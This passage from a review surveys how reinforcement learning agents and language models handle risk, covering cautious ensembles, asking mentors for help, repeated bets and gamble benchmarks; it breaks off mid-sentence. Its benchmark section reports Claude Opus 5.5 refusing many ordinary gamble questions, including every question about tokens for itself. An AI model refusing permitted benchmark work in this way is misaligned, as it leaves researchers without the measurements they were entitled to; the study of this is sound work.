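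In both tasks, the designer had listed the catastrophe as a possible outcome and specified its penalty. A credal set can then give the catastrophe a plausible probability without any examples of it, but can't cover outcomes missing from the model. The car also always observed which cell it was in. Löhr and colleagues leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees.

### Caution in unfamiliar situations

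A designer may not be able to list the dangers in advance. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) train many neural networks, each with different starting values, to predict rewards from the same experience. Their predictions tend to match in familiar situations and differ in unfamiliar ones. The agent repeatedly samples N networks, averages the k least favourable and improves its policy against that average. With k = 1 and N = 20, this approximates CVaR at 5%, applied to the agent's uncertainty about the reward instead of to chance.

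In the simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for choosing the matching action. An eleventh action, which amounts to asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the agent sees pictures of clothing. An ordinary agent asks for help with fewer than 2% of them. The 1-of-20 agent asks for help with 29% if it optimises one policy for all the images together, and 89% if it considers each image separately. When it considers letters separately, it asks for help with 68% of them, and most of the letters it tries to classify look like digits, such as "o" and "s". It still asks for help with fewer than 2% of actual digits.

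The agent has to learn this caution. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, increasing the agent's risk aversion no longer made it ask for help more often. The networks hadn't seen enough examples to learn that the eleventh action, asking for help, reliably gives a small reward.

In another task, agents learned to drive with obstacles only beside the road, and the penalty for hitting one rose with speed. When obstacles later appeared on the road, ordinary agents kept driving at almost full speed, while cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer of them. The cautious agents had data on collisions beside the road, and some of their networks predicted that a collision on the road would be just as bad.

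Mohammedalamen and colleagues proved that their method converges to a nearly optimal policy for the k-of-N measure, assuming that the agent knows all the transition probabilities and is uncertain only about rewards. This assumption is a serious restriction for catastrophic termination, because an unknown hazard is an unknown transition probability. They note that when transitions are uncertain, a sound algorithm apparently has to consider policies that depend on the whole history. The guarantee also depends on the networks' predictions. If all the networks make the same mistake about a new situation, the agent has no reason to be cautious.

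Such mistakes can persist when the agent never finds out what some of its actions earned. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies agents that always receive rewards but observe them only when someone or something is monitoring. In one example, a robot waters plants in a room and sees its rewards only in the left half. A single network that predicts the missing rewards lets the robot water the plants properly in both halves. But if the right half also contains cacti, which the robot loses reward for watering, it waters them about as often as the plants. The network's squared prediction error was about two billion times as large for unobserved rewards as for observed ones.

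The cautious version used 500 networks in a room with cacti in both halves and five unfamiliar kinds of plant on the unmonitored side. The ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode. The 1-of-10 agent watered it 19% as often, and watered ordinary plants 16% to 29% more. As in the driving task, the agent had seen a related harm, since it could observe the result of watering a cactus on the left.

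An earlier method that stores the estimated rewards in a table is guaranteed to converge under certain conditions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling list the main ones: the agent must be able to visit every state infinitely often, it must have some chance of observing each reward, and the rewards it observes must be truthful. An agent whose run ends permanently on the first bad visit can't meet the first condition.

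### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy (2019) argues in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that some outside knowledge is necessary. In one environment, action a earns 1 at every step and action b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. In another, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee a good result in both. Methods that keep exploring at random eventually enter every such trap they encounter.

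Kosoy's agent can delegate a step to an advisor, who acts in its place while it watches. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a stretch of time. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers likely enough, and delegates if not. The check works because the advisor, by assumption, never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

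As γ approaches 1, the agent's total shortfall from the best policy grows at most as the 3/4 power of the horizon 1/(1 − γ), and the number of delegations grows at most as the 1/4 power. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on the shortfall rises eightfold and the bound on delegations doubles, so both shrink relative to the horizon.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, a state that the agent can see, an advisor who takes a best action with at least some minimum probability, and a list of hypotheses that includes the true environment. The bound on the shortfall grows with the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses and all other factors set to 1, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds a million steps.

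The condition on the advisor fails if the world is already dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe can strike at any step until someone enters the right code. An advisor who searches for the code at random doesn't qualify, because every delay risks a permanent loss. A related theorem allows the advisor small losses while the danger lasts, as long as its actions are sound afterwards. In one example, as the codes get longer and catastrophes rarer, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches zero, even though the advisor alone almost always fails. The agent does better because it only has to try a fixed list of candidates, while the advisor can recognise the right code but has to search all possible codes to find it.

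Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, object that a finite list of environments is unrealistic for many applications, and their agent has no such list. In each round it sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. It never observes how risky its actions were. Its score is the probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities for each round.

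This score is much stricter than an average. If an agent has a 1/T risk of catastrophe in each of T rounds, its average risk approaches zero as T grows, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is only about 37%. Plaut and colleagues require the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round and the agent's to approach zero, while the agent asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

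Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Such an agent can avoid catastrophe if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for standard online learning, and if the problem has a property they call local generalisation. This property means that if the mentor took some action for a similar input, taking it now adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two inputs. With a constant of 0.1 and a distance of 0.01, for example, copying the earlier action adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk in that round.

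This guarantee doesn't protect the agent from a danger that neither it nor the mentor can see, because it only ensures that the agent does almost as well as the mentor. A mentor who can see more than the agent doesn't fit the model, which treats the mentor's action as a function of the agent's input. In the hidden-hazard example, such a mentor would go fast in the safe world and slow in the dangerous one. The two worlds look identical to the agent, so copying the mentor's action from the safe world could be fatal in the dangerous one.

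Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an extension to MDPs with irreversible actions and no resets. The gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's, and the number of questions the agent asks, both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Plaut acknowledges that the algorithm has to measure the similarity of states perfectly, which is unrealistic.

Tests in the video game CoinRun suggest that recognising an unfamiliar situation is hard in practice. An agent that trained with a coin at the right-hand end of every level ignores the coin when it is somewhere else and runs to the end. Plaut and collaborators let the agent ask a mentor to take over for the rest of the level. The two best rules for when to ask were to ask when the agent gave no action a high probability, and to ask at random at each step. More sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs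 did no better than choosing at random whether to ask at the start of a level. Asking at random at each step works because an agent still playing has probably missed the coin, and missing it does no harm. If the mistake ended the run, the agent would ask too late.

An agent without a mentor may still have a safe fallback action. Plaut reports a theorem for an agent that can either follow its trained policy or take a fallback that always earns zero. The agent knows how far each situation is from its training and tries its policy only in situations close enough to explore safely. Its average shortfall from the best choices approaches zero if rewards change gradually with distance and each situation is drawn independently. Catastrophic termination can violate both assumptions. A robot near a cliff may earn its usual reward at every step until it goes over the edge, and after that it has no more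 situations to learn from.

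## Does the training environment set a learned agent's attitude to risk?

An agent's training environment clearly affects how much risk it takes, but that alone doesn't show that the agent has acquired an attitude to risk. In most experiments so far, the difference in risk-taking could come from what the agent has learned about the odds, or from gaps in its experience.

### Telling an attitude from a belief

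A clean test keeps the learning algorithm and the objective fixed, changes one feature of the training environment, and compares the agent's choices with the best policy for that environment. The comparison is necessary because the best policy is more cautious in some environments than in others. Chen's Q-learning agents near ruin played safe in growing environments and gambled in declining ones, as a perfect maximiser of expected return would have done.

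Suppose a trained agent with γ at 0.99 always goes slow in the two-speed example. If the hazard of going fast is 2%, going slow maximizes expected return, since the risk-neutral threshold is 1%. If the hazard is 0.5%, always going fast has an expected return of 134 and always going slow has 100, so the agent gives up a quarter of the return it could expect. The agent may be averse to risk, its estimate of the hazard may be above 1%, or it may have tried going fast too rarely in training to learn its value.

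To separate these explanations, a tester can show the agent the hazard in both training and the test, and find the hazard value at which it switches to slow. If the only problem was a wrong belief about a hidden hazard, the agent should switch near 1%. A risk-averse agent will switch at a lower value. If extra practice at going fast raises the switching point, poor exploration was at least part of the cause.

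When the hazard stays hidden, the training environment also determines the agent's prior. For example, suppose two agents have the same algorithm and objective, but one trains in the earlier hidden-hazard example, where 20% of worlds are dangerous, and the other in a version where 70% are. Going slow has the higher expected return only when more than 60% of worlds are dangerous, so the first agent learns to go fast and the second to go slow. They keep these behaviours when tested in the same world, and the slow agent never finds out whether its caution is necessary. An observer would probably call one bold and the other timid, although both maximise expected return and differ only in how likely they expect danger to be.

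### A baseline: five risk settings on one task

In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) varied the objective across five agents and kept the environment the same. Their experiment is useful here mainly because one of the agents was supposed to be risk-neutral.

An ordinary learner moves its estimate of a value in proportion to δ, the difference between what it got and what it expected. Delétang and colleagues multiply each move by:

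2 / (1 + e^(−βδ))

In their notation, a negative β means risk aversion, the opposite of the sign convention used for the entropic measure above. At β = −1, an outcome one point better than expected moves the estimate 0.54 times as far as usual, and one point worse moves it 1.46 times as far. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the estimate settles at the entropic value, which is the mean plus β/2 times the variance. With other distributions it settles at a different value, though in their test a higher β still gave a higher estimate.

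The main test used bandits, tasks where an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. One option paid a fixed amount and the other a random amount with a variance of 0.5. Both the fixed amount and the random option's mean changed between episodes, which each lasted 20 rounds. The agents had a recurrent memory, so they could learn a general strategy for working out a new bandit as they played, which researchers call meta-training. At β = −1, the random option should be worth 0.25 less to the agent than its mean.

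Delétang and colleagues examined the agents' choices in the last round. As β rose from −1 to 1, the agents mostly shifted from choosing the random option only if its expected payoff was higher to choosing it even if its expected payoff was lower. The two risk-averse agents also chose erratically over a wide range of payoffs, which the researchers couldn't clearly explain. The agent with β = 0 was slightly risk-averse. The researchers attribute this to the random exploratory moves it made in training, but didn't test the idea.

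In a second task, a strong wind blew agents about on their way to a reward near water. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return. Agents spent more time in the water as β increased, and the most risk-averse agent sometimes failed to reach the reward.

### Training worlds that help or hinder the agent

Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, left the objective alone and changed how the environment responds. Their agent always maximises expected return. During training, however, the environment takes the agent's own value estimates into account when it picks what happens next:

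new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β · the agent's value for that outcome)

With a positive β the agent is luckier than it should be, and with a negative β it is unluckier.

The agent chooses between two urns of ten marbles and is paid for one marble drawn from its choice: 1 for green, 0 for white and −1 for red. In the test, one urn contains only white marbles, so it always pays 0. Suppose the other has eight green marbles and two red ones, so its true average payoff is 0.6. If β is −1 and the agent values each marble at its payoff, the tilted chance of drawing green in training falls from 80% to 35%. The average payoff then falls to −0.3, so an agent that has learned this correctly chooses the all-white urn.

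Grau-Moya and colleagues trained five agents for each value of β and tested each agent on all 66 possible mixtures in the second urn, with 100 arrangements of the marbles per mixture. This gave 33,000 decisions for each β. At β = −1 the agents chose the white urn most of the time. They took the mixed urn more often as β increased, especially when its payoffs varied a lot. At β = 0 they were close to, but not exactly, neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that noise in the training updates or Q-learning's known tendency to overestimate values may be the cause, but leave the question open. An agent trained with a nominally neutral objective may therefore not be neutral, so a tester has to measure the baseline.

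It is unclear whether these agents acquired an attitude to risk or a false belief. They could see exactly which marbles each urn contained, but had learned that draws go against them. The two explanations are hard to distinguish from behaviour, because the entropic measure is equivalent to an opponent who shifts the probabilities against the agent. More training on fair urns might distinguish them, since fair draws should correct a false belief without changing an objective, but Grau-Moya and colleagues didn't retrain their agents this way. In a version where the agents had to discover the contents over 20 draws, fair draws during the test did not remove the effect. The agents' choices were fairly stable after the eighth draw, and those with a negative β still favoured the safe urn.

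A different experiment in the same paper comes closer to the clean test, although it involves unfamiliar objects rather than known odds. Twenty agents learned about red, white and green marbles. A further agent received only the average and spread of their value estimates, and it also trained on blue marbles, which the twenty had never encountered. Blue marbles were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version of the experiment. The test added yellow marbles, which were new to all the agents. The further agent avoided urns with more yellow marbles if blue had been bad in training, and sought them out if blue had been good.

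The same thing happened in a room where the agent could see only two tiles in each direction. Agents with good experience of blue marbles picked up more of the unfamiliar grey ones than agents with bad experience. In both tasks, every agent had the same algorithm, objective and test, and only the payoff of one kind of marble in training differed. So the training environment can set a general attitude to the unknown. This attitude is reasonable if new things tend to resemble earlier new things. No marble ended the episode, so the experiments don't show how one fatal blue marble would have affected the agents.

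### When repeating a bet makes agents cautious

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) changed only the number of times an agent makes the same bet in an episode. In each bet, the agent chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that halves it with probability p and otherwise doubles it.

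An agent that maximises expected wealth should take the risky action as long as 2(1 − p) + 0.5p is above 1.2, which holds until p reaches 53%. An agent that maximises its long-run growth rate should stop much earlier, at 37%, where 2^(1−p) × 0.5^p equals 1.2. The process is "non-ergodic", meaning that the average over many runs differs from what happens over time in a single run. At p = 45%, for example, 20 risky bets multiply wealth by 278 on average and 20 safe ones by 38. But the median risky run only quadruples wealth, and a few very lucky runs account for the high average.

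Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 deep Q-networks, a standard kind of deep-learning agent, for each combination of p and number of bets. Agents that made one bet per episode switched to the safe action at about 53%. With repeated bets, the switching point soon moved towards 37%.

In a second experiment, agents chose what share of their wealth to put into an investment that either tripled or lost 80% of its value. With a single round, they came close to the policy that maximises expected wealth, which is to invest everything if the chance of winning exceeds 29% and nothing otherwise. With up to 20 rounds, they moved towards the Kelly fraction, which is 37.5% of wealth when winning and losing are equally likely.

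Verbruggen and colleagues consider growth the right goal and treat the shift as an improvement, and most investors would probably agree. If the goal is expected wealth, though, the cautious agents made a mistake, because the same action maximises it however often the bet is repeated. If winning and losing are equally likely, investing everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 every round.

The agents probably missed this because of what they saw in training. After 20 rounds of investing everything, mean wealth is 12,000 times the starting amount, but median wealth is only 0.6% of it. Fewer than 1% of runs reach the mean. As Verbruggen and colleagues note, typical outcomes dominate an agent's experience, so it learns mostly from runs in which investing everything lost money. The loss function in the first experiment may have had a similar effect, because it gives large errors less weight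 than a squared error would.

An agent takes too much risk when its data contain too few disasters, and too little when they contain too few windfalls. Both can happen even if the agent has no preference for or against risk. The experiment covers only the shortage of windfalls, because wealth in these gambles can shrink but never reaches zero.

### Caution from missing feedback

An agent can also become cautious because it stops collecting evidence about options that have given it poor results. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) proposed this as an alternative to explanations of risk aversion based on the traits of people and organisations. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove and then avoided cold ones too.

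This happens because a learner keeps choosing an option it overestimates and so corrects the error, but stops choosing an option it underestimates, which leaves that error in place.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payoff of 0 and a gamble that pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. It takes the gamble until its average result falls below zero, then switches to the sure payoff for good. The two options are equally good on average, but half of these agents drop the gamble after one try, 75% within ten tries, 92% within 100, and all of them eventually. If the gamble pays 1 with probability 0.6, it is better than the sure payoff by an average of 0.2 per try, yet two thirds of agents still eventually abandon it. Someone who watched only their later choices would conclude that most of them dislike risk.

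Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that still sample an option they think is inferior, but less often. An agent that could see the reward an abandoned gamble would have given wouldn't develop this bias, because it would keep correcting its estimate.

The effect also arises when an agent learns across episodes. Suppose the hazard in the two-speed example is 0.5% and γ is 0.99. The agent tries always fast for one episode and compares the result with the 100 that always slow returns. The fast run has a 29% chance of ending early enough to return less than 100. An agent that then stopped going fast would never learn that always fast returns 134 on average.

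An agent that learns only within a single run can become too bold about fatal risks, because it can learn from surviving them but not from its own termination. If information from failed runs carries over to later ones, as it normally does in training, bad luck can instead make the agent too timid.

Evolved learning rules can produce the same caution. In 2002, Yael Niv and colleagues evolved the learning rules of simulated bumblebees that foraged for nectar. The bees learned efficiently and were also risk-averse, even when they had evolved in a world without risk. Niv and colleagues concluded that the aversion was a direct consequence of learning well from rewards. This makes it hard to attribute the aversion to dangers in the environment where the bees evolved.

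In 2015, Arend Hintze and colleagues found that risk aversion evolved in simulations only in populations of fewer than 1,000, or in larger ones split into groups of at most 150, and only if the gamble was rare and had a large effect on an individual's reproductive success. The strategies in these simulations are learned through natural selection, and an individual that loses badly leaves few or no descendants. That is closer to permanent termination than anything in the bandit experiments, but the individuals don't have to infer a hidden danger.

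Selective feedback may also explain why Delétang and colleagues' neutral agent appeared slightly risk-averse. They compared it with an ideal agent that knows the random option's mean, but their agent had to learn that mean within 20 rounds. Even a perfect learner will sometimes abandon the random option after a few poor draws, so in the last round, when the two options are equally good, it should choose the fixed payoff more than half the time. Part of the apparent aversion may be good exploration, and comparing the agent with a perfect learner instead of one that already knows the mean would show how much.

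### Meeting danger in unfamiliar levels

Agents can also run into danger because they fail to apply what they learned in training to a new environment. In the best-known early test of this, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) varied the number of training levels and counted how often agents ended an unfamiliar level in catastrophe.

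Each gridworld had 25 cells, including one goal worth 1 and one lava cell worth −1. Reaching either ended the episode, and an agent that reached neither within 50 steps scored 0. In one version the agent saw the whole map, and in the other it first saw only the cells next to it and uncovered more as it moved. Deep Q-networks that performed perfectly on their training maps still walked into lava on new ones, even after training on 1,000 maps.

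Two simple changes made catastrophes less common. One was to average the value estimates of nine separately trained networks, which reduced the effect of any single network overvaluing a lava cell. The other was to add a blocker, a classifier trained on past accidents that rejected any action it classified as more likely than not to be catastrophic. However, with more than 100 training maps, agents with the blocker solved fewer new maps than the unmodified agent, possibly because it rejected too many harmless moves.

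Averaging did not help significantly in CoinRun, the video game that Plaut and collaborators also used. Kenton and colleagues trained sets of five agents on 10, 25, 50 or 200 levels, with lava as the only obstacle. The combined agents fell into the lava about as often as single ones, though they did slightly better with ten training levels. A jump in CoinRun can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change course in the air. OATML, the Oxford research group where the work was done, suspects that combining several agents' choices at each step also makes movement incoherent and a bad jump more likely.

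When the five agents had trained on ten levels, their disagreement still improved predictions of whether a catastrophe would happen on the next step, so an agent could use it as a signal to call for human help. It improved predictions less when the agents had trained on more levels or when the predictions were for ten steps ahead.

These results concern how well agents recognise danger more than their attitude to it, because the agents had the same objective whether they trained on few maps or many. Hiding most of the gridworld map reduced the share of new maps that agents solved but made little difference to the share on which they ended in lava. One likely reason is that agents could always see the neighbouring cells, including any lava, before they moved.

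*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) varies how dangerous the training environment is. It trains deep Q-networks on two small tasks in which a random action replaces the agent's choice up to 70% of the time, then tests them without this interference. In one task, Cliff Walking, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff.

If 10% of moves are random, an agent next to the cliff has about a 2.5% chance of falling at each step, or roughly 22% over ten steps. If half of all moves are random, the chance over ten steps is about 74%. An agent trained in the second environment should therefore keep well away from the edge. If it still does so in a test with no random moves, it will look risk-averse but may only be repeating a habit that was correct in training. To tell the difference, a tester would have to measure the agent's path as well as its return.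 In the standard version of the task, a fall sends the agent back to the start with a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent always observes its position.

### Does one risk setting suit every task?

A designer choosing an agent's risk setting needs to know whether a setting that works in one environment will work in another. In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (2023), Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues tested this on six Safety Gym tasks, which paired each of two simulated robots with three jobs to do among obstacles.

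The method ranks the episodes in each training batch by return and gives the worse ones more influence on the policy. A parameter η sets how much more influence they get. At η = 0.5, the worst 5% of episodes get about 13% of the total weight, and the best 5% get under 2%. At η = 0, every episode counts equally, as in ordinary training.

In five of the six tasks, η = 0.5 gave a higher total reward and fewer accidents than two standard risk-neutral methods. The sixth needed a milder setting of 0.25. When Markowitz and colleagues capped the number of accidents, the pessimistic agents earned more reward than the others at the same accident level in all six tasks.

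The ordinary agents must have stopped short of the best policy, since their average return was lower, as with the risk-neutral planner in Light-Dark. Markowitz and colleagues found that pessimistic training kept the agents' behaviour more varied, which helped them explore, and directed learning to the situations they handled worst. Because the more cautious objective improved learning here, attitudes to risk can't explain all of the difference between the trained agents. Accidents in these tasks reduce the reward but don't end the episode.

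*Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) instead trains the agent with a different risk preference at each decision. The tests cover navigation at sea and indoors, with three sets of 50 new layouts at each of several difficulty levels. At sea, the advantage over training under a fixed neutral policy was largest in the hardest environment, which has complex vortices and collision hazards. Indoors, varying the preference at each decision did much better than choosing one CVaR level for each episode. The benefit was smaller when the trained agent acted on CVaR at 25%, which leaves out three quarters of the returns it has learned to predict. How well a risk setting works after training thus seems to depend on the settings used in training.

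### Foragers that lose their senses

*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (Hayes, 2026) tests agents that can run out of energy. Each agent forages on a grid of 49 cells with three resources and three threats. It receives noisy directions to the nearest resource and the nearest threat, along with its energy level, the time and a signal when it is standing on a resource. Threats reduce reward and energy, and the episode ends when energy runs out, all the resources are gone or 40 steps have passed.

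Some agents used an ordinary recurrent network and others a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses in loose imitation of neurons. Hayes tested them under ten observation conditions, with 20 trained copies of each model and 1,000 episodes per copy in each condition. An episode counted as a success if the agent collected all three resources, ran into threats fewer than three times and didn't waste too many attempts at eating. The best success rates were:

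| What the agent observed | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Normal observations | 98% |
| Half of the resource cues missing | 70% |
| Half of the resource and threat cues missing | 72% |
| Resource signal two steps late | 41% |
| Severely degraded cues | 31% |
| No resource signal | 26% |
| Several problems at once, with no resource signal | 0% |

The ordinary recurrent network performed best overall. But its success rate doesn't measure its attitude to risk, because an agent that fails may have been too bold, too timid or lost. When half of the resource cues were already missing, removing half of the threat cues as well didn't change the best result, perhaps because an agent could hit two threats and still succeed.

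According to theory, the best amount of caution depends on how much energy an agent has left. The agents kept track of their energy, since Hayes could identify low energy from their internal activity with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for predicting a collision with a threat in the next five steps was only 0.58. However, hiding the energy reading from trained agents lowered their success rate by less than one percentage point on average, so they may have made little use of it when deciding what to risk, although the spiking agents also had other internal signals related to energy. A direct test would compare how close the agents went to threats at high and low energy with how close the best policy would go.

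### The missing combination

| Study | What varied | Is the hazard hidden? | Can the run end for good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delétang and colleagues, bandits | the objective | payoffs unknown at first | no |
| Grau-Moya and colleagues | luck in training, and payoffs of unfamiliar marbles | in some versions | no |
| Verbruggen and colleagues | number of repeated bets | no | no |
| Kenton and colleagues | number of training levels | partly, but nearby lava is visible | yes |
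| Markowitz and colleagues | the objective, across six tasks | no | no |
| Hayes | reliability of observations | partly, through noisy threat cues | yes |

None of these studies combines a hidden hazard, permanent termination and a training environment whose danger varies systematically while the algorithm and objective stay the same. Few other studies seem to do so.

Kenton and colleagues' experiment with partly hidden maps comes closest to testing this. The agent had to explore to find the goal, and lava ended the episode. But they varied how many maps the agent saw, not how dangerous the maps were. Every map had exactly one lava cell, and stepping on it was always fatal, so the agent had no probability to misjudge. Hayes's foragers had noisy information about threats and could lose the rest of their run, but there were always three threats, and the experiment measured competence rather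 than attitude to risk.

The experiments that measure choices between safe and risky options have no fatal outcomes, which limits what they imply about termination. Selective feedback makes a learner too cautious about a gamble after losing it, but this can't happen in the same way within a run if a loss ends that run.

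## Do language models keep the same attitude to risk across settings?

Newer language models answer questions about simple gambles more consistently than older ones, but their answers poorly predict how much risk they take in other settings. The size of the stakes, who benefits and the format of the question can all change a model's choice.

The agents in the previous section started with no knowledge and learned the odds from experience. With a language model, a tester can describe a gamble in words, including the probabilities, and ask for a choice. Bad luck or missing feedback in earlier rounds can't explain the answer, since there were no earlier rounds. The model's attitude to risk comes from pretraining on human text and from later training, in which developers reinforce the answers and actions they want. Choosing between described gambles is a different test from a task in which the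 model acts step by step and can lose the rest of its run.

### Choices between described gambles

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a series of choices between a sure payment and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In the basic version, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the sure payment ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The sure payment at which a model switches away from the gamble is its certainty equivalent, the sure amount it values as much as the gamble. A risk-neutral model has a measured certainty equivalent of about 9.5, because it gambles when the sure payment is 9 and usually takes the sure payment when it is 10, the gamble's expected value.

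OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards that value, from 7.6 for GPT-4.1 to 9.3 for GPT-5.1 and 9.5 for GPT-5.6. Their answers also varied less when the question changed in ways that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. In a larger test of four frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 each gave almost the same answer across dozens of rewordings. Claude Opus 5's answer shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure payments together or one at a time. The reported figures measure spread, so they show that Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although Mikaelson and colleagues write that it was more stable than the others.

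They also compared older and newer models from seven families across 21 settings, including investment, medicine and farming. The story around the numbers changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in 13 settings and GPT-4o's in ten, but changed their successors' choices only in the investment setting. In six of the seven families, the newer model chose the option with the higher expected value more often.

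Newer models may be more consistent because they calculate each option's expected value and choose the larger number, rather than because they have a more settled attitude to risk. Most of the older models could do the calculation too, but they more often based their choice on the story instead. Among replies that chose the higher expected value, the share that ignored the story altogether rose from 35% to 93% between the two GPT models. A model that is consistent for this reason may be less consistent when a task doesn't supply numbers to multiply.

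Even the newest models changed their choices with the stakes, and some with the beneficiary:

| Model | Certainty equivalent in tokens: for itself / for a human / for another AI | Discount for risk on a $10 gamble | Discount for risk on a $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.5 / 9.5 / 9.5 | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 / 9.1 / 9.5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5 / 9.5 / 9.5 | 10% | 24% |
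| Claude Opus 5 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 9.5 | 5% | 15% |

The discount is the percentage by which the certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payoff, and the dollar figures are approximate. Sonnet 5 looks risk-neutral with tokens, but when millions of dollars are at stake, it gives up almost a quarter of the average payoff to avoid risk. A company that tested it only on tokens, or even on small sums of money, would misjudge how it would manage a large fund.

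Opus 5 was furthest from risk-neutral when the gamble concerned its own autonomy. In one scenario, it could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take an even chance of 80 or 10. It chose the 14, although the gamble averages 45, and explained that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. If that explanation is accurate, the choice shows little about its attitude to risk, because a model that doesn't want more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values the prize.

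Opus 5.5's attitude to risk was hard to measure because the model refused so many questions. It refused every question about tokens for itself, and it refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first but only 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions.

In the scenarios closest to catastrophic termination, a bad result triggered a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized. Models were risk-averse and very stable in these scenarios, perhaps because they treated the threshold as a limit they must not exceed. But the bad result always had a 50% probability. Mikaelson and colleagues note that safety researchers may care more about very unlikely disasters, which the study's gambles don't include.

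### A described game that can end early

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models their coin game, in which the player chooses between a sure 1 and a toss that wins or loses 10. An agent that starts with 1 and stops if it goes bankrupt should toss first in a three-round game but take the sure 1 first in a ten-round game.

Three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, made the right first choice in both versions of the game. Two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, took the sure 1 in both. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly, they also took the sure 1 in the three-round game. Their apparent attitude to risk therefore depended on how long they could reason.

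Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the quick answers as implicit risk aversion that comes from limited reasoning. A simpler explanation, which does not involve a dislike of risk, is that the models compared the average payoffs for one round, 1 and 0, and ignored the bankruptcy rule.

Correct choices didn't always come from correct reasoning either. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly treated bankruptcy as a final budget of zero. In the ten-round game, it counted a loss as the full −10, although the agent had only 1 to lose. The same mistake in the three-round game would have led it to take the sure 1.

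Jarne Ornia and colleagues present these results as qualitative. They asked each model only for its first choice, so no model had to play on after a win or detect that its budget was running low. The prompt also stated every probability.

### A balloon that may burst

Psychologists developed the Balloon Analogue Risk Task to measure risk-taking in people. The player pumps up an imaginary balloon without knowing when it will burst, and each pump adds to a temporary reward. The player can stop at any point and keep the reward, but loses it if the balloon bursts first.

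Suppose each pump adds 1 and the balloon is equally likely to burst on any pump from the first to the tenth. A player who plans to stop after k pumps succeeds with probability (10 − k)/10, so the expected reward is:

k · (10 − k) / 10

The expected payoff is highest at five pumps, where it equals 2.5. After four successful pumps, the next has a 1 in 6 chance of bursting the balloon and is just worth the risk. After five, the chance is 1 in 5 and the player has more to lose, so stopping is better. Each successful pump brings the burst closer, whereas surviving a fast step in the hidden-hazard version of the two-speed example was evidence of safety.

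The task is a small version of the hidden termination problem, except that a burst ends only one balloon. The player can apply what it learned to the next balloon, but an agent whose run ends permanently may not get another attempt.

Early language models did badly in the balloon task. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven psychology experiments and found that in this task models either never took a risk or always risked everything. Llama 2 70B and its chat-trained version behaved in opposite ways but got the same score.

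In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (October 2026), Kocielnik, Song and colleagues compared what models report about themselves with how they approach the balloon task and a similar card game. They used four open models with seven to eight billion parameters and two questionnaires, one on general personality and one on willingness to take risks. For both the games and the questionnaires, they measured the probability each model gave to each possible answer.

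Instead of only comparing the answers, they changed the models from inside. Activation steering adds a fixed pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it works. If a single attitude to risk controlled both the questionnaires and the games, a pattern that increased risk-taking in one should increase it in the other. The results depended on where the pattern came from:

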